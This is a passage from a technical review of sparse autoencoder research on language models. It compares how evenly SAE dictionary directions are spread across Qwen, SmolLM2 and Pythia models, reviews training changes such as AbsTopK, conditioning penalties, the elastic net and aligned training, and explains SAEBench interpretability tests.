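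Eleven of the 24 SAE decoders come from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection published by the developers of the Qwen language models. Ten come from EleutherAI's *sae-SmolLM2-135M-64x*, a set of SAEs for a language model with 135 million parameters. EleutherAI also published the remaining three, for Pythia-160M.

All 24 are TopK SAEs. Labels such as "L0_50" in the *Qwen-Scope* file names mean that $k=50$, not that training used an L0 penalty. Borobia and colleagues list a "JumpReLU-style" recipe among those they covered, but none of the SAEs in their results table used one. The measurements therefore don't test the L0 penalty.

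In the original JumpReLU recipe, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so we expect JumpReLU's feature directions to follow the data too. But JumpReLU can activate different sets of latents from TopK, which could affect how crowded the directions become. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs would be suitable for testing this, and measuring the crowding would require only their decoders.

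### How uneven the dictionaries are

Each of the 40 matrices had a higher ratio than its random counterpart. Their ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, compared with 1.0000 to 1.0005 for the random matrices. The table shows the SAEs and ten SAEs for an untrained copy of SmolLM2, which are not among the 40.

| Language model | SAEs | Active latents | Ratio to the floor | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
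| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 50 | 1.0055 to 1.1849 | 1.0001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 50 | 1.0178 to 1.2018 | 1.0000 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4 | 50 | 1.0306 to 1.1704 | 1.0001 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 64 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 64 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 | 1.0001 |
| SmolLM2-135M, untrained | 10 | 64 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 1.0001 |

This confirms the third claim for TopK SAEs, but the excess is often small. The median of the 24 SAEs is about 1.06, and 17 of them are below 1.1. The agreement of all 40 is also less surprising than it sounds, because random directions are almost perfectly even, so any clustering is likely to make a dictionary less even than they are.

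The ratio varies much more with the layer than with the width of the dictionary. In the three Qwen models, SAEs from middle layers were the least even, and those from the deepest layer measured were closest to the floor. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.0812 at layer 4, 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at layer 30. SmolLM2 did not follow this pattern. Its ratio was lowest at layer 3, reached its highest value of 1.1351 at layer 18, and fell to 1.0253 by layer 21.

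Borobia and colleagues isolated the effect of width by comparing the three Pythia SAEs, which share a layer and a value of $k$. The ratio was 1.0674 for the SAE with about 4,000 latents, 1.0749 for the middle one, and 1.0734 for the one with 65,536. The wider dictionaries were therefore no easier to read with weighted sums, and not much harder, at least in this layer.

Massive activations probably don't explain the high ratios in the Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* discarded activations of extreme length during training. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and often belonged to the first token of a text. Yet these two models still had the highest ratios in the study.

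### The same recipe on an untrained model

TopK training might make leverages unequal on any data, in which case the objective would reduce evenness, not just fail to promote it. Random directions can't rule this out, because they haven't gone through training. The SAEs for an untrained copy of SmolLM2 are a better comparison. EleutherAI trained one set of SAEs on the finished model and another on a copy with random weights, using the same recipe, text and ten layers. Both sets had 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

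In all ten layers, the SAE for the untrained copy was closer to the floor than the SAE for the trained model. The difference was largest at layer 18, where the ratio was 1.1351 for the trained model and 1.0064 for the untrained copy, and smallest at layer 3, where the ratios were 1.0105 and 1.0045. The untrained copy's ratio also hardly changed from layer to layer. TopK training therefore doesn't produce a large excess on every kind of data. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned, not the fitting of an SAE.

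Their claim that the untrained copy's SAEs return to the floor is slightly too strong. The excess for those SAEs was still tens of times that of random directions, and the lowest ratio among the 24 SAEs for trained models, 1.0055, falls within the untrained copy's range. Depending on the layer, the untrained copy's excess was between 5 and 43 percent of the trained model's. This excess could come from the SAE objective or from structure in the untrained model's activations, which still depend on the text.

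The comparison supports the view that the objectives are indifferent to evenness over the view that they oppose it, but it doesn't show that SAEs just copy the arrangement of a model's features. In the example with French texts and dogs, the features were perfectly even, and the dictionary became uneven because the two features occurred together. A trained model might also have evenly arranged features that occur together or lie along curves, and SAE training could crowd latents around them. An untrained model would have fewer such features, so its SAEs would be more even under this explanation too.

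Artificial data could separate the two explanations. SynthSAEBench, for instance, has known feature directions, so one could compute their ratio and compare it with the ratio for an SAE trained on the data. If the two ratios were similar, the SAE would have reproduced the unevenness of the features. A higher ratio for the SAE would mean that training had added to the unevenness.

If a network stores some features close together, a faithful dictionary has to be uneven, so a high ratio is not a defect. The MLP matrices give this some support. Their ratios, which started at 1.0083, were also higher than those of random directions, although no SAE was involved. A network's own weights can therefore have unequal leverages. But each column of an MLP matrix belongs to a neuron, and a neuron often responds to several features, so the columns' leverages may not reflect how the features are arranged.

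The causal conclusion rests on this one pair of models, the only such pair Borobia and colleagues knew of. SmolLM2-135M is also small, and EleutherAI trained both sets of SAEs on its MLPs. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* are trained instead on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The study's highest ratios come from the residual stream, and there is no comparison with an untrained model for them.

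### Dead latents

A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, but its direction still counts towards the leverages. For example, a dictionary could have live latents at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and a fourth latent that never becomes active. The dictionary is perfectly even, with a ratio of 1, if the fourth direction is at 135 degrees, but the ratio is 1.25 if it is at 45 degrees. The SAE produces the same output in both cases. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that solving it would require activations to identify the live latents.

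Dead latents can also make a dictionary look much more even than its live latents are. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 live latents in 100 dimensions, with 800 directions spread evenly over half of the dimensions and 200 over the other half. The ratio for these latents is 1.4. Adding 1,000 dead latents that still point in their random initial directions lowers the ratio for the whole dictionary to about 1.05.

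Dead latents are probably a minor concern for the eleven SAEs from *Qwen-Scope*, which used the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its released SAEs. But they matter for the comparison between the trained and untrained SmolLM2. If more latents died on the untrained model, its dictionaries would look more even for that reason alone. Counting the dead latents in both sets would show whether this happened, which requires running the two models on text.

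### Toy networks with an L2 or an L4 loss

The largest differences in the paper come from networks that aren't SAEs. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks to apply the ReLU function to each of many sparse inputs, usually with twice as many inputs as neurons. Some networks minimised the average square of the output error (the L2 loss), and others minimised its average fourth power (the L4 loss). These losses measure output error, whereas the L0 and L1 penalties apply to an SAE's code.

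With the L2 loss, the ratio rose from 18.6 in networks with 50 neurons to 32.3 in those with 400. With the L4 loss, it stayed between 1.0001 and 1.0006, closer to the floor than the ratio for random directions of the same shape. In an earlier experiment with 100 features and 50 neurons, the leverages under the L2 loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, so some features had almost a whole dimension to themselves and others had almost none. Under the L4 loss, they all lay between 0.48 and 0.52.

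An error of 1 on a tenth of the outputs and an error of 0.32 on all of them have about the same average square, 0.1, but their average fourth powers are 0.1 and 0.01. This suggests why the L2 loss can tolerate a network that handles some features well and neglects others, while the L4 loss favours spreading the error over all of them.

Borobia and colleagues attribute the high ratios to the L2 networks giving some features much shorter columns than others. SAEs also minimise a squared error, but this mechanism can't raise their ratios because their directions have length one, either already or after the scaling in this study. An SAE that neglects a rare feature has no latent for it, rather than a latent with a short column.

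The networks with the L4 loss became almost perfectly even, although their loss has no term for evenness either. So we can't infer from the lack of such a term whether training will produce even directions.

### What unevenness costs in linear readability

The ratio measures the smallest average cross-talk that any choice of weights can achieve, so the fourth claim is true by definition if "worse to read" means only that this minimum is higher. The definition doesn't settle how large the effect is. In the least even SAE, at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, the mean squared cross-talk is at least 20 percent above the floor. The root mean square gives the typical effect on a reading: one unit of another latent changes it by about 1.7 percent of a unit, compared with 1.5 percent at the floor. If 49 other randomly chosen latents were active, each with a coefficient of 1, the typical error would be about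 0.12 instead of 0.11.

Latents differ in leverage, and those with less have a larger typical error. At the average leverage for this shape, $1/16$, the typical error in the same situation is 0.11, but for a latent with half that leverage it is 0.15. A researcher who relies on one latent should therefore check that latent's leverage rather than the ratio for the whole dictionary.

Active latents aren't chosen at random, though. Borobia and colleagues also give a formula for the average reading error on actual data. If $A$ is the table of cross-talk between all pairs of latents, with zeros on its diagonal, and $C=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ contains the average products of their coefficients, the total squared error is

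$$\mathrm{tr}(A^\top A\,C).$$

Rare latents have little effect here, and the cross-talk from two latents that are often active together can add up or cancel. Computing $C$ requires activations, which the study didn't use. An uneven dictionary could therefore be better or worse on real text than its ratio suggests, depending on which latents are crowded.

#### The point of guaranteed failure

The study also reports the number of active latents at which some latent is certain to become unreadable. Suppose every coefficient is 0 or 1 in the dictionary with directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and we want to know whether the latent at 45 degrees is active. On its own, it produces the activation $(0.71, 0.71)$. If it is inactive and up to two latents can be active, the possible activations include $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The point $(0.71, 0.71)$ lies on the line between these two, so no weighted sum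 can put it above a cut-off and both of them below. If at most one latent can be active, a weighted sum can detect the 45-degree latent. This limit applies to linear probes and to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, which compare a weighted sum with a fixed threshold.

A latent with low leverage is vulnerable because a combination of other latents with small coefficients can reproduce its direction. Borobia and colleagues prove that a latent with leverage $h_i\le 1/2$ can't be detected in this way in every case if the number of active latents may reach

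$$s \ge 1+\sqrt{\frac{(F-1)\,h_i}{1-h_i}},$$

where $F$ is the number of directions. They originally stated the result for all leverages below 1, but an outside audit found counterexamples above $1/2$. The correction didn't affect any of their measurements.

In each of the 40 matrices, the first latent reached this point at between 13 and 45 active latents, which was 4 to 40 fewer than in the random matrix of the same shape. However, most of these SAEs use enough latents to reach guaranteed failure even if all leverages were equal. With equal leverages, the formula gives guaranteed failure at 26 active latents for the shape of the SmolLM2 SAEs and about 30 for the Pythia SAEs, and both use 64. For the two Qwen models with 2,048 dimensions, it gives 48, and their SAEs use 50. The exceptions are the three SAEs for Qwen3-8B, which also use 50. An even dictionary of their shape would not reach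 guaranteed failure until 68 active latents, but the trained dictionaries reach it before 50.

Borobia and colleagues describe a random dictionary as "still safe" at sparsity levels where a trained one already fails. This doesn't follow from the formula, which only gives a point by which failure is certain. Failure can happen earlier. The latent at 45 degrees fails with two active latents, although the formula guarantees failure only at three. In one of the toy networks, the formula predicted failure at 11 active features, but the measured limit was 4. The random dictionaries could therefore also contain unreadable latents well before the point where the formula guarantees failure.

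The measure is also a worst case because it counts a latent as unreadable if any combination of active latents makes the cut-off fail, including combinations that never occur in text. SAEs and linear probes can therefore work with far more active latents than the formula seems to allow. The measure is not independent evidence for the ratio, since both depend only on the leverages.

Borobia and colleagues qualify the fourth claim. They present the excess as a difference in leverage and avoid calling random dictionaries "better conditioned", because a dictionary can have perfectly equal leverages and still contain duplicate directions. They also didn't compare the ratio with reconstruction, steering or any other result that SAE users care about, and they name this as the question they would most like others to take up.

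Evenness may not make a dictionary any easier for a human to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained language models with SAEs on models with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for the two sets of latents were about equal across several model sizes and layers. If the same holds for the SmolLM2 SAEs, the nearly even dictionaries of the untrained copy are no easier to interpret than the uneven ones of the trained model.

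## Training for geometry directly, and what it costs

The most direct way to get a more even dictionary is to add the term that the standard objective lacks. For example, an SAE could minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}(u_i\cdot u_j)^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of overlap between directions. The second term is half the frame potential, apart from a constant, so minimising it alone gives a tight frame.

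For the three inputs at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the penalty makes reconstruction worse. With $k=1$ and no penalty, the directions match the inputs, the error is zero and the ratio to the cross-talk floor is 10/9. If the two outer directions turn outwards by a small angle $\varphi$, the error on their inputs is $\sin^2\varphi$, which grows with the square of the angle, but the penalty falls in proportion to the angle. Any positive $\beta$ therefore moves the outer directions off the features. With $\beta=0.1$ they turn by about 5 degrees. With a very large $\beta$ they turn by 15 degrees, which lowers the ratio to 1 and raises the average squared error to 0.045.

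In this example the features themselves lie close together, so the penalty makes the dictionary less faithful. The same penalty can help if the overlap comes from training. Under full feature absorption, the New York latent points midway between two perpendicular features and has an overlap of 0.71 with the city latent. The correct directions have no overlap, so the penalty pushes the latents towards them. Chaudhry and colleagues mention SAEs that penalise overlap to reduce absorption. But nobody knows beforehand which kind of overlap a real dictionary contains, so low overlap alone isn't evidence of better latents.

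A penalty on the sum also permits duplicates, because the duplicated basis is a tight frame. Penalising only the largest overlaps would rule out duplicates, but it takes more computation. The sum can be computed from the frame operator, while finding the largest overlaps requires comparing directions pair by pair.

### AbsTopK: one latent for two opposite directions

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another, and measured the effect of each. They first replaced TopK with AbsTopK, which ranks pre-activations by absolute value. If the pre-activations are 3, −2.5 and 1, TopK with $k=2$ keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5.

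The paper that introduced this encoder, *AbsTopK*, argues that many concepts have two opposite ends, and that an SAE with non-negative coefficients must split each of these concepts between two latents. In one demonstration, using pairs of sentences that differed by a single word, the same latent had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman". On four language models with up to 4 billion parameters, AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at most values of L0. It also beat JumpReLU, but that comparison is weak because the JumpReLU threshold was set by hand rather than learned.

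The same experiments used latents to steer models towards safer answers. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3. TopK reached 78.2, and a direction computed from labelled examples reached 80.6. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, AbsTopK also scored slightly higher than TopK on both tests.

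Nelson and colleagues could not reproduce AbsTopK's lower reconstruction error. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=40$ on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2, whose activations both have 768 dimensions. AbsTopK had a higher error than TopK on both models, which they say may be due to differences in the training procedure.

They also repeated each run with different seeds and matched the latents between each pair of runs. They measured code agreement as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs. They computed it once with the SAE's own encoder and once with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower solver, applied to the same dictionaries. The table shows the results for all three changes. For the conditioning measure, lower is better.

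| Model | SAE | Squared error | Conditioning measure | Agreement, own encoder | Agreement, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | The same with multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
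| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| | AbsTopK with penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| | The same with multistep encoder | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On Pythia, switching to AbsTopK brought the largest gain in agreement, from 0.398 to 0.631. With 40 active latents, two runs shared about 31 instead of 23. Better conditioning can't explain the gain, because the conditioning measure stayed at 0.183. This is a little surprising, since two opposite directions have a squared overlap of 1, so removing many such pairs should have lowered the measure. The TopK dictionaries probably had few opposite pairs to begin with.

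### A penalty on the directions that compete

The second change adds the conditioning measure itself to the loss. As before, the set $S$ for each input holds the $2k$ latents with the strongest pre-activations. The program draws a random vector $n_S$ with one normally distributed entry for each of them and computes

$$\frac{\|D_S^\top D_S\,n_S\|^2}{|S|}.$$

Averaged over random draws, this equals the conditioning measure plus one, and one draw per input is enough for training. Nelson and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments. The penalty adds almost nothing to the training time.

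This penalty acts on near neighbours that are never active together, such as two adjacent latents on a tiled circle, because an input that activates one also gives the other a high pre-activation. Unlike a penalty on all pairs, it doesn't act on two latents that respond to entirely different inputs.

On Pythia, the penalty lowered the measure from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.10 for random directions, and raised reconstruction error by only 1 percent. Agreement under the solver improved from 0.398 to 0.472, as one would expect from the theory of conditioning, but agreement between the SAEs' own encoders fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, both kinds of agreement improved. Nelson and colleagues report these averages without their spread over pairs of runs, so small differences may not mean much.

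They use the solver as an oracle, meaning a stand-in for the best possible encoder. On real activations it didn't behave like one, because its codes agreed less between runs than the encoder's did in every row of the table. This may be because the solver chooses latents one at a time. If two directions fit almost equally well, a tiny difference between the dictionaries can change an early choice and therefore all the later ones.

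### A better encoder for the same dictionary

The third change is the multistep encoder, which corrects its estimate of the code over five rounds. It mattered most in tests on artificial data, for which Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. AbsTopK learned nearly the same directions in every run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between matched latents. The solver's codes agreed at 0.914, but the encoder's agreed at only 0.487. The multistep encoder raised the encoder's agreement to 0.997 and reduced the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001.

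TopK did much worse than AbsTopK on these data, but the comparison was unfair to TopK. The true coefficients could be positive or negative, so TopK would have needed 8,192 latents to represent everything AbsTopK could represent with 4,096. The conditioning penalty made no difference because the directions were random and the measure was already at the value expected for random directions.

In a second data set, the true directions were crowded into clusters. The penalty lowered the conditioning measure from 0.229 to 0.095, but the error rose from 0.303 to 0.319. Adding the multistep encoder, with the penalty still in place, reduced the error to 0.040 but raised the measure back to 0.230. This suggests that an accurate dictionary for crowded features has to be crowded, and that the dictionary with the best conditioning had moved away from the true directions, as in the example with three inputs.

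On real activations, the SAE with the multistep encoder had the lowest error of the four. Its supports agreed less between runs than those of plain TopK, although on Pythia its codes as a whole were closer, with a relative distance of 0.297 compared with 0.492 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues say their SAEs have both lower error and better stability than TopK. If stability means agreement between supports, the multistep version doesn't achieve both on real activations, and neither does the version without that encoder, which has better agreement but a higher error. They suspect that training fails to find the right solution, since the encoder is clearly powerful enough. Training the multistep version on Pythia took about five hours, compared with four for TopK.

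None of the changes made the latents clearly more useful. Nelson and colleagues scored their Pythia SAEs on four tests from SAEBench:

| Test | TopK | AbsTopK | AbsTopK with penalty | The same with multistep encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (lower is better) | 3.974 | 4.004 | 4.003 | 3.906 |
| Sparse probing | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.293 |
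| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

The last two rows test whether switching off a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others. The penalised SAE did a little better there than AbsTopK without the penalty, and Nelson and colleagues take this as a hint that conditioning matters in practice. But TopK had the worst conditioning and the best score for removing spurious correlations. They suggest this test favours TopK because a coefficient of zero has a clearer meaning when coefficients can't be negative. *AbsTopK* reports the opposite on Qwen3-4B, where its own encoder did markedly better than TopK on the same test. SAEBench scores vary so much between training runs that differences of this size may be due to chance.

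### Stabilising the code instead of the directions

Chaudhry and colleagues keep a ReLU encoder and change the penalty on the code. Their loss, which they call an adaptive elastic net, is

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i\,|h_i|+\lambda_2\|h\|^2 .$$

The last term limits how strongly the ideal code can react to a small change in the activation. The weights $w_i$ are meant to reduce shrinkage. The program keeps a running average $\bar h_i$ of each latent's coefficient and compares it with $\bar h_{\text{ref}}$, the mean of these averages over the most active 5 percent of latents:

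$$w_i=\sqrt{\bar h_{\text{ref}}/\bar h_i}\,,$$

limited to the range from 0.01 to 10. A latent with a quarter of the reference activity therefore pays twice the basic penalty, and one with four times the reference activity pays half. Training starts with equal weights, because a latent that is inactive early on would otherwise face a high penalty before it had learned anything.

The extra terms contain only coefficients, so they can affect the directions only indirectly and may not improve them. A coefficient of $a$ on one latent adds $a^2$ to the last sum, but splitting it equally between two identical latents adds only $a^2/2$. The term makes the code more stable for a given dictionary but also rewards near-duplicates. Statisticians call this the grouping effect of the elastic net. Without the adaptive weights, the active directions on Pythia-70M were extremely ill-conditioned, with the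 largest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix typically more than $10^{13}$ times the smallest.

The next table compares the full method with TopK on Pythia-70M (4,096 latents) and Llama 3.1 8B (131,072 latents). The fifth column shows overlap, which is the 90th percentile, across the dictionary, of each direction's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour.

| Model and target L0 | SAE | Dead latents | Explained variance | Overlap, 90th percentile | Largest overlap |
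|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | TopK | 2.3% | 0.680 | 0.326 | 0.986 |
| | Elastic net | 6.6% | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.936 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | TopK | 13.9% | 0.760 | 0.329 | 0.989 |
| | Elastic net | 1.3% | 0.719 | 0.628 | 0.963 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | TopK | 88.0% | 0.505 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| | Elastic net | 55.4% | 0.199 | 0.143 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | TopK | 80.3% | 0.656 | 0.438 | 1.000 |
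| | Elastic net | 39.3% | 0.469 | 0.218 | 0.989 |

The elastic net always lowered the largest overlap, but it roughly doubled the 90th-percentile overlap on Pythia and halved it on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues mark higher values as better in their Pythia table and lower values as better in their Llama table, so their method scores better in both. The rise on Pythia would be expected if the squared penalty encourages groups of similar latents. The Llama figures are harder to interpret because they include dead latents, which made up more than half of the elastic net's dictionary at an L0 near 32.

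The elastic net explained less variance than TopK at every L0 on both models. On Llama, with about 32 active latents, it explained 0.199 of the variance, compared with 0.505 for TopK. Even with 126 active latents, it explained less than TopK did with 32.

In these experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without its usual auxiliary loss, so that they could compare the methods without special measures against dead latents. That is a fair test of their explanation for dead latents, but it doesn't show an advantage over TopK as people normally train it. Gao and colleagues kept most of their latents alive with countermeasures that included this loss. Since dead latents raise reconstruction error, the auxiliary loss would probably also have widened TopK's lead in explained variance.

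The elastic net did use its latents more evenly. On Pythia-70M with about 128 active latents, the most active tenth of the dictionary accounted for 48 percent of all activity, compared with 86 percent for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to their weights, which they say penalise the most active latents more strongly. Their formula actually penalises those latents less, so something else must be the cause, perhaps the squared penalty.

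The elastic net improved both measures only on artificial data. In that data, 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions all shared a strong common component. At an L0 near 16, 41 percent of the elastic net's latents were dead, and it explained 0.507 of the variance. TopK still explained 0.470, although 98 percent of its latents were dead and it had only about 24 left from which to choose 16.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

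Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each latent's encoder weights $g_i$ relative to its own direction by requiring

$$g_i\cdot u_i=1 .$$

This is the same condition that makes a linear reading correct when a latent is active alone. It leaves cross-talk from other latents unconstrained, as well as the angles between directions. To enforce it, the program trains an unrestricted vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder weights from it:

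$$g_i=a_i+\frac{1-a_i\cdot u_i}{\|u_i\|^2}\,u_i .$$

The idea came from the observation that, in several released SAEs, the products $g_i\cdot u_i$ formed two groups, one near zero. Latents with a low product were less likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and tended to get lower automated interpretability scores (correlation 0.32).

Brzozowski and Chung tested the constraint on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In ReLU SAEs it improved reconstruction at the same L0, and in the smallest dictionaries it reduced dead latents from about 20 percent to almost none. Directions were also more similar across seeds. Aligned SAEs did better on the test for removing spurious correlations at every L0 in Pythia, but only above an L0 of about 110 in Gemma.

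Brzozowski and Chung attribute the better agreement to the constraint removing a freedom to rotate the encoder relative to the decoder. But on Pythia it removes only one of 768 degrees of freedom for each latent, so the encoder weights can still point in many directions. The drop in dead latents may explain part of the improvement, since a dead latent's direction depends largely on its random starting point and rarely matches anything in another run. They also compared only the directions, which can be stable even when the codes are not.

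Weight tying, a stricter constraint, sets the encoder weights equal to the directions. It also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse. The dictionary with directions 120 degrees apart shows a likely reason. For $u_1=(1,0)$, both $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.58)$ satisfy the alignment condition, but only the second corrects for cross-talk from $u_2$, and weight tying rules it out.

### Restricting where directions can point

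In 2025, Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which require every direction to be a weighted average of activations, so that it lies in the convex hull of the data. According to Nelson and colleagues, this constraint made the directions more similar between runs. Brzozowski and Chung dispute this, attributing the similarity to the runs' shared starting points, which came from clustering the data, and say they show this in a separate study. The constraint doesn't spread the directions out, because averages of activations that are close together can also be close together.

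Mendoza-Smith restricts the directions much more severely. In an expander SAE, each direction has non-zero entries in only a few positions, chosen at random before training. The encoder reuses the directions, and TopK selects the latents. With seven entries per direction on Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder had 293 times fewer values to learn than an ordinary one, and the SAE recovered 84 percent as much language-model performance as an ordinary SAE. Allowing more entries narrowed the gap.

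Two directions are exactly at right angles if their nonzero entries share no position. With seven nonzero entries in 2,048 dimensions, this is true of about 98 percent of pairs. But the average squared overlap is no lower than for ordinary random directions, because the restriction only concentrates the overlap in fewer pairs. If all seven entries are equally large, for example, a pair that shares one position has an overlap of 1/7, and averaging the squared overlap over all pairs gives 1/2,048, the same as for random directions.

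Mendoza-Smith proves that codes are unique if any $2k$ directions together occupy enough different positions and the entries of each direction are similar in size. The condition is

$$2\kappa^2\varepsilon<1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of positions lost to collisions and $\kappa$ is 1 if all the entries are equally large. In the main experiment, on Pythia-70M, $k$ was 64 and the activations had 512 dimensions. With seven entries each, 128 directions would have 896 entries in 512 positions, so $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.43 and $\kappa$ would have to stay below 1.08. Mendoza-Smith accordingly offers the theorem as motivation for the design, without claiming that it covers the trained SAEs.

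Matryoshka SAEs have no geometric term or constraint, but they can reduce overlap indirectly. If the smallest nested portion contains a latent for American cities and none for New York, the city latent has to be active on texts about New York to reconstruct them. The New York latent, in a larger portion, then only has to add what the city latent leaves out, which is at a right angle to the city direction. This discourages absorption and the overlap that comes with it. But small portions also encourage hedging, so overlap could rise or fall overall.

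### Where geometry and reconstruction compete

In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia and DINOv2, the penalised SAE with the multistep encoder had better conditioning and lower error than TopK. The improvement in error came from the encoder. With the encoder held fixed, the penalty raised the error by only about 1 percent while bringing the directions most of the way to the random value.

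The large losses occurred in methods that restrict something other than overlap. The elastic net penalises the coefficients, and the expander SAE can represent a feature with a single latent only if the feature's direction is concentrated in the few positions allowed. Aligned training improved reconstruction, but Brzozowski and Chung didn't measure its effect on overlap.

When the network's own features lie close together, an accurate dictionary's directions must also be close together, so spreading them apart inevitably conflicts with accuracy. The clearest case is the clustered artificial data, where the SAE with by far the lowest error was also the worst conditioned. If a penalty barely raises the error on real activations, most of the crowding may have been unnecessary, or the squared error may change too little when directions shift slightly away from the true ones.

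## Whether people can read the features

Penalties on overlap change a dictionary's directions, but people learn what a latent responds to by looking at the texts on which it is active, and those depend on the encoder. If we replaced every direction in a trained SAE with a random one and left the encoder alone, the reconstructions would be useless, but each latent would still be active on the same texts and a reader would describe it the same way. The geometry of the directions can therefore affect this kind of interpretability only indirectly, through the encoder that training fits to them.

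### How researchers score a latent

The simplest method is to show a person the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask what they have in common. This takes too long for tens of thousands of latents, so most studies use a language model as the reader. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 latents per SAE in four steps:

1. They collect texts that activate the latent, mark the tokens on which it is active, and ask a language model to describe the pattern.
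2. They assemble 14 other texts. Two activate the latent very strongly, two more activate it to varying degrees, and ten are random.
3. A language model reads the description and the unmarked texts and predicts which of them activate the latent.
4. The score is the share of correct predictions.

If none of the random texts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" gets ten of the 14 right, a score of 0.71. The useful range of the score is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1. One of the Gemma Scope SAEs averaged 0.84.

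In "fuzzing", another version of the test, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In "simulation", which takes more compute, the judge predicts how strongly each token activates the latent. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that the judge's answers correlate with people's, but they caution that such scores may miss what a researcher learns by studying latents by hand.

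Feature absorption also barely affects the score. If the latent for American cities stays inactive on New York, the judge makes a mistake only when New York appears among the ten random texts.

### Tests with labelled concepts

Other tests start from a known concept and measure how well the SAE isolates it. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues use 35 tasks, such as recognising the language of a text or the profession in a biography. They pick the latents whose average coefficients differ most between texts with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on one, two or five of them.

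Targeted ablation tests what happens when latents are removed. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using texts in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of texts. If this raises the accuracy from 0.6 to 0.75, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 0.9, the score is $(0.75-0.6)/(0.9-0.6)=0.5$. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one of several classes and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect.

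The RAVEL test replaces values instead of removing them. For example, it copies some of the coefficients for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". Ideally, the language model's answers then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. SAEBench also measures absorption, reconstruction, and whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge. It has eight measures in total, including the automated interpretability score.

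Another way to evaluate SAEs uses words with several meanings, such as "bank". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites one such evaluation, by Minegishi and colleagues (2025), as part of the evidence that SAEs are sensitive to their training settings and starting points.

### Does better reconstruction predict the other scores?

Karvonen and colleagues measured reconstruction by how well the language model still predicted text when it had to use the SAE's output. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best. TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka and p-annealed SAEs followed in that order, and plain ReLU SAEs came last. (P-annealing gradually changes the form of the L1 penalty during training.)

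The order was quite different on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two ablation tests. P-annealed SAEs did better than gated ones on absorption, although their reconstructions were worse. ReLU SAEs were last on absorption, RAVEL and both ablation tests, as their poor reconstruction would suggest, but they had the best single-latent probing scores above an L0 of 200.

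Comparing reconstruction at a given L0 thus identified the weakest objective but ranked the others poorly. The automated interpretability score doesn't help much with the ranking either, because earlier studies rarely found that it differed significantly between objectives.

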